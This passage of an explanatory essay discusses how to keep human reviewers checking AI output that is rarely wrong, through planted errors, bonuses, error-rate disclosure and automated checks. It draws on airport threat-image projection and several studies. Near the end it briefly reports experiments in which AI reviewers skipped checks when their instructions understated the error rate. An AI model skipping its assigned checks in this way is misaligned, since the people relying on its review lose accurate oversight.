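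The proposal has not been tested, but Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. Comparing scores as well as errors would show whether the drills had made students too suspicious of good advice.

### False weapons in real bags

Airports have planted errors for years. Their X-ray machines typically project pictures of guns, knives and bombs into 1% to 4% of the images of passengers' bags. When a security officer reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. If it was, the officer has to inspect the bag again without it.

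Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers detected more of them as time went on, but the data can't show whether they became better at the job or came to recognise the pictures.

Performance on the false images predicted performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose detection rate on false images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. On average, officers found 79% of the real items. They found a larger share of the false images, so detection rates on those images overstate how many real threats officers find.

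Every officer saw the false images, so this doesn't show that planting images improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested that in four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among L's, and only 10% of the displays contained one. Students found more of the rare T's when the experimenters added 50 displays that contained a T, or a mixture of displays with and without one, and gave feedback on each added display.

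In another experiment, 81 people looked for either a T or an O. They found 68.7% of the ordinary targets without planted displays and 74.4% with them. People seemed to improve mostly because they believed targets were more common. Planting helped even without feedback, but only for the kind of target the experimenters planted more often. With feedback, it also helped somewhat for the other kind.

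These experiments used far more planted targets than airports do. The targets made up 17% or 25% of the displays in the blocks that included them, compared with a goal of 2.9% at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted false images detected more threats than airports that didn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

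### People may learn to spot only the planted kind

Becker and colleagues also found that planting helped only with targets like the planted ones. When all the planted targets were T's, people got better at finding T's but not O's. Eye tracking showed that in displays without a target, people looked first at the letters that resembled the kind planted most often but didn't look at more letters overall, which may explain the result. A worker who keeps encountering planted wrong dates may likewise start looking at dates but still overlook missing conditions.

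Another danger is that planted errors look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 security officers 600 airport images. In about one image in six, the false weapon lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, which made officers about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss it. These flawed images lowered the airport's overall miss rate slightly, from 12.8% to 11.7%.

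It takes work to plant errors that aren't too easy to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI models easily found the first errors because they were so basic, and the researchers made better ones partly by deleting text. Someone planting an error in a contract summary could similarly leave out a condition attached to an offer.

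*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected. These resemble the errors workers need to catch, but an organisation can only reuse the kinds that somebody has already caught.

### Paying for results

Rewards raise g, the value of catching an error to the person who catches it. But Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases pay only on whether the submitted work is right, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and people value money in proportion to its amount, the cost is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate.

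The office worker's example shows why. A check raises the chance that a summary is right from 98% to 99.6%. To make up for the experienced disadvantage of 0.68 minutes, the worker would need a bonus of 42.5 minutes' pay (0.68/0.016) for each right summary. Over 1,000 fully checked summaries, the bonuses would add up to about 700 hours' pay, nearly all of it for summaries that the AI got right without the check.

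The worker would catch 16 errors, so a bonus of 42.5 minutes' pay for each would cost only about 11 hours' pay in total. But the bonus per catch has to grow as errors become rarer, and people who rely on small samples respond little to a large payment they seldom receive. Paying for catches may also encourage people to report trivial changes as errors, so someone has to decide which catches count.

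Yin and colleagues propose planting errors at random and paying a bonus for each one corrected. In the simplest version of their model, effort runs from 0 to 1, and the worker's best level is the share of items with planted errors times the value of the bonus. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is worth 10 units, effort is 0.5, however rarely the AI makes a mistake by itself. The model assumes that workers know all the rates and calculate their best response. Under that assumption, a 1% share with a bonus of 50 is equivalent, but it would not be for someone relying on small samples.

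### Paying for independent work

*When Thinking Pays Off* derives a bonus from the rational user's decision to accept AI advice or solve the task alone. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the person's effort. The person accepts the advice when:

P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β ≥ P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

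which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort feels worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept advice from any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. A bonus θ for solving the task correctly alone changes the condition to:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The distortion disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, which is 1.25 pence in this example. A larger bonus makes people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

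The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Everyone had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's suggestion and how confident it was, then either accepted the suggestion or chose from 16 categories themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per right answer. The second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen it themselves, however confident the AI was. The third also earned 3 pence per right answer, but their bonus for choosing it themselves was 6 pence and applied only when the AI wasn't confident. The most anyone could earn for answers was £1.80 in every group.

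| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
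| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance, including where people should have accepted. The targeted bonus improved accuracy most where people do better than the AI. The flat bonus encouraged gaming, and some participants said they had chosen to answer alone just to collect it, even when they agreed with the AI. The 45.4% probably overstates this gaming, since people who work out the right answer themselves will often agree with the AI.

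The evidence is convincing for the fall in acceptance but not for the gain in accuracy. The targeted bonus produced an overall gain of only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be indistinguishable from chance with 60 people per group. The paper reports the gain as highly significant, apparently because its weighting greatly inflates the sample size. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer photographs.

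The problem with the flat bonus was predictable from the formula. For someone who is right 60% of the time and values their effort at half a penny, the neutral bonus is about 0.8 pence, but the experiment paid 3 pence. With that bonus, the person should never accept the AI's suggestion, however good it is. Similarly, if an office paid workers for every contract they opened, they would probably open many contracts and read little of them. The office would do better to pay for caught errors, or to ask workers for the clause that supports a date.

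### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Telling people the error rate changes their estimate of e, so it helps only those who underestimate e. It raised checking considerably in Trattner's simulations, but its influence fades as people see more apparently correct answers. In the earlier example, accepting 30 summaries without noticing a problem was enough to undo the effect, so at ten summaries a day the organisation would have to repeat the figure about every three days.

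Telling people which summaries are risky is more useful. Suppose all the errors are in one fifth of the summaries, such as those of scanned contracts, so that 10% of that fifth are wrong. If the worker checks only those, checking takes an average of 0.2 minutes per summary and catches as many errors as checking them all. The true advantage rises from 0.6 to 1.4 minutes. The experienced advantage of checking a risky summary is also positive, at 0.6 minutes, so workers can learn from experience that these checks are worth the effort, without planted errors or bonuses.

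The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The photograph experiment gives only weak support for using confidence labels to point people to risky items. Without a bonus, people accepted far more advice on pictures where the AI did better than they did. But every group saw the labels, so people may have been responding to the pictures rather than the labels.

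### How many errors to plant

Suppose that missing a planted error costs the office worker the equivalent of 20 minutes and that the system always reveals the miss. The worker gets no reward for catching errors. Without planting, a check saves the worker an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 minutes in experienced losses and takes one minute. If p is the share of summaries with a planted error, checking breaks even when:

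0.32 + p × 0.8 × 20 = 1

p = 0.68/16 = 4.25%

Someone who averages over a long history therefore needs about 4% of summaries to contain a planted error. Someone who recalls five cases will check if at least one of them was a case where checking visibly paid. If v is the share of such cases, the worker checks half the time when:

1 − (1 − v)⁵ = 0.5

v = 1 − 0.5^(1/5) = 12.9%

Checks catch 80% of planted errors, and real errors that would have surfaced contribute 0.3 percentage points to v. The planted share must therefore be (12.9 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 16%. The table shows roughly how often each kind of learner would check if they knew how both options would have turned out.

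| Summaries with a planted error | Checks that visibly pay | Person who recalls five cases checks | Gradual learner (rate 0.1) checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | about 10% |
| 4.25% | 3.7% | 17% | about 30% |
| 16% | 13% | 50% | over 80% |

Only someone with a very low learning rate would behave as the break-even calculation assumes. Even the gradual learner gives recent cases too much weight for that.

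An organisation that tested only a 4% planting rate might wrongly conclude that planting errors doesn't work. A better pilot would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would have errors planted in 4% of summaries and lose 20 points per missed error, the second would have 4% and 80 points, and the third would have 16% and 20 points. The last two groups have the same average incentive, so Yin and colleagues' rational worker would check equally often in both. But people who recall five cases would check about 17% of summaries in both 4% groups and 50% in the 16% group. The pilot should measure how often people open the contract for ordinary summaries, because the number of planted errors they catch also depends on how hard those errors are to spot.

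### What planting costs

The 20 minutes in this calculation shouldn't be real working time. Suppose the 4.25% dose of planted errors raised checking from 10% to 30% of summaries, and each planted error that people missed led to a 20-minute review. Over 1,000 summaries, the extra checks would save about two hours, but the reviews would take nearly eleven hours. The scheme would save time only if people checked more than 70% of summaries. Using points towards a bonus instead of reviews would avoid most of this waste.

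Making the errors also takes time. At the 16% dose, an organisation needs about 160 planted errors per 1,000 summaries. If each takes two minutes to write and verify, that adds up to 320 minutes, while better checking could save at most 540. An AI system could write the errors faster, but someone would still have to confirm that they are errors and that workers could reasonably find them.

Planting errors can also damage trust. At the 16% dose, more than one in six summaries the worker sees is wrong, although the AI gets only one in 50 wrong. Some workers may stop using the system. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make people anxious or too sceptical, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend a conversation after each drill to explain its purpose. Telling staff in advance that drills will happen, but not when, would probably reduce resentment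 too. The airport officers knew they were being tested with false images.

People may also start treating every error as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that security officers who see threats only as false images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no false image is present. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects as well. An office worker who reports an odd date and learns that it wasn't planted might similarly conclude that the date is correct.

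The most serious risk is that a planted error gets into real work. If 4.25% of summaries contained planted errors, a team of 120 people who each handled ten summaries a day would receive about 51 of these errors daily. If they checked 30% of the summaries, they would miss about 39. Software that failed to stop one in 1,000 of the missed errors would let one into real work about every five weeks.

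Blocking the summary isn't always enough, because the worker may already have read the wrong date and repeated it on the phone. The system should immediately show the summary without the planted error and have the worker judge it again, as at the airport, in case it contains a real one. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills when an email is urgent. For work such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

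### Replacing routine checks

All these measures try to keep people checking, but Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Bastani and Cachon argue that, as AI errors become rarer, an organisation may reasonably rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Another option is to automate routine checks, as Anthropic has done by default for many users of its coding agent.

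Even a mediocre automated check can do better than a person who rarely checks. Suppose it flags half of the wrong summaries and 5% of the correct ones, and the worker checks only those. Among 1,000 summaries, it flags 10 wrong ones and 49 correct ones. The worker spends 59 minutes checking them and catches eight of the 10 errors. The total loss is about 1,260 minutes, compared with 1,400 if the worker checks everything.

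This arrangement also improves the worker's feedback. About 13.6% of the worker's checks now catch an error, slightly more than the 12.9% needed by someone who recalls five cases, and all of these errors are real. About 1.1% of the summaries that the software doesn't flag are wrong, which is below the 1.25% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the worker is right to accept them.

The software may miss the same kinds of error every time. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, different AI models caught surprisingly different errors, which suggests using several of them together. If two models each caught half of the errors, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch three quarters. But even a group of models might miss whole categories of error. Lijo's experiments showed that AI reviewers can skip checks when their instructions understate the error rate.

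The main objection to automated checks is that people get even less practice and feedback. The office worker now compares about three summaries a week with their contracts instead of up to fifty, and only about once every ten weeks hears about an error the software missed. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites evidence that passive reliance on AI can erode expertise. If the software got worse or failed, the worker might be less able to take over, and it might be months before anyone noticed.

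People can practice checking in training as well as in live work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who experienced an aid's failures during training later checked it more carefully, though often still not carefully enough. Training sessions could include many planted errors of different kinds without any risk that one reaches a client.

To find out what the software misses, people would also have to check a random sample of the summaries it doesn't flag. If the team of 120 checked 5% of these, it would catch about ten missed errors a month, enough to notice fairly soon if the number doubled. But fewer than one in a hundred of these checks would find an error, so the people doing them would learn to see them as a waste of time, unless the organisation planted errors in the sample.
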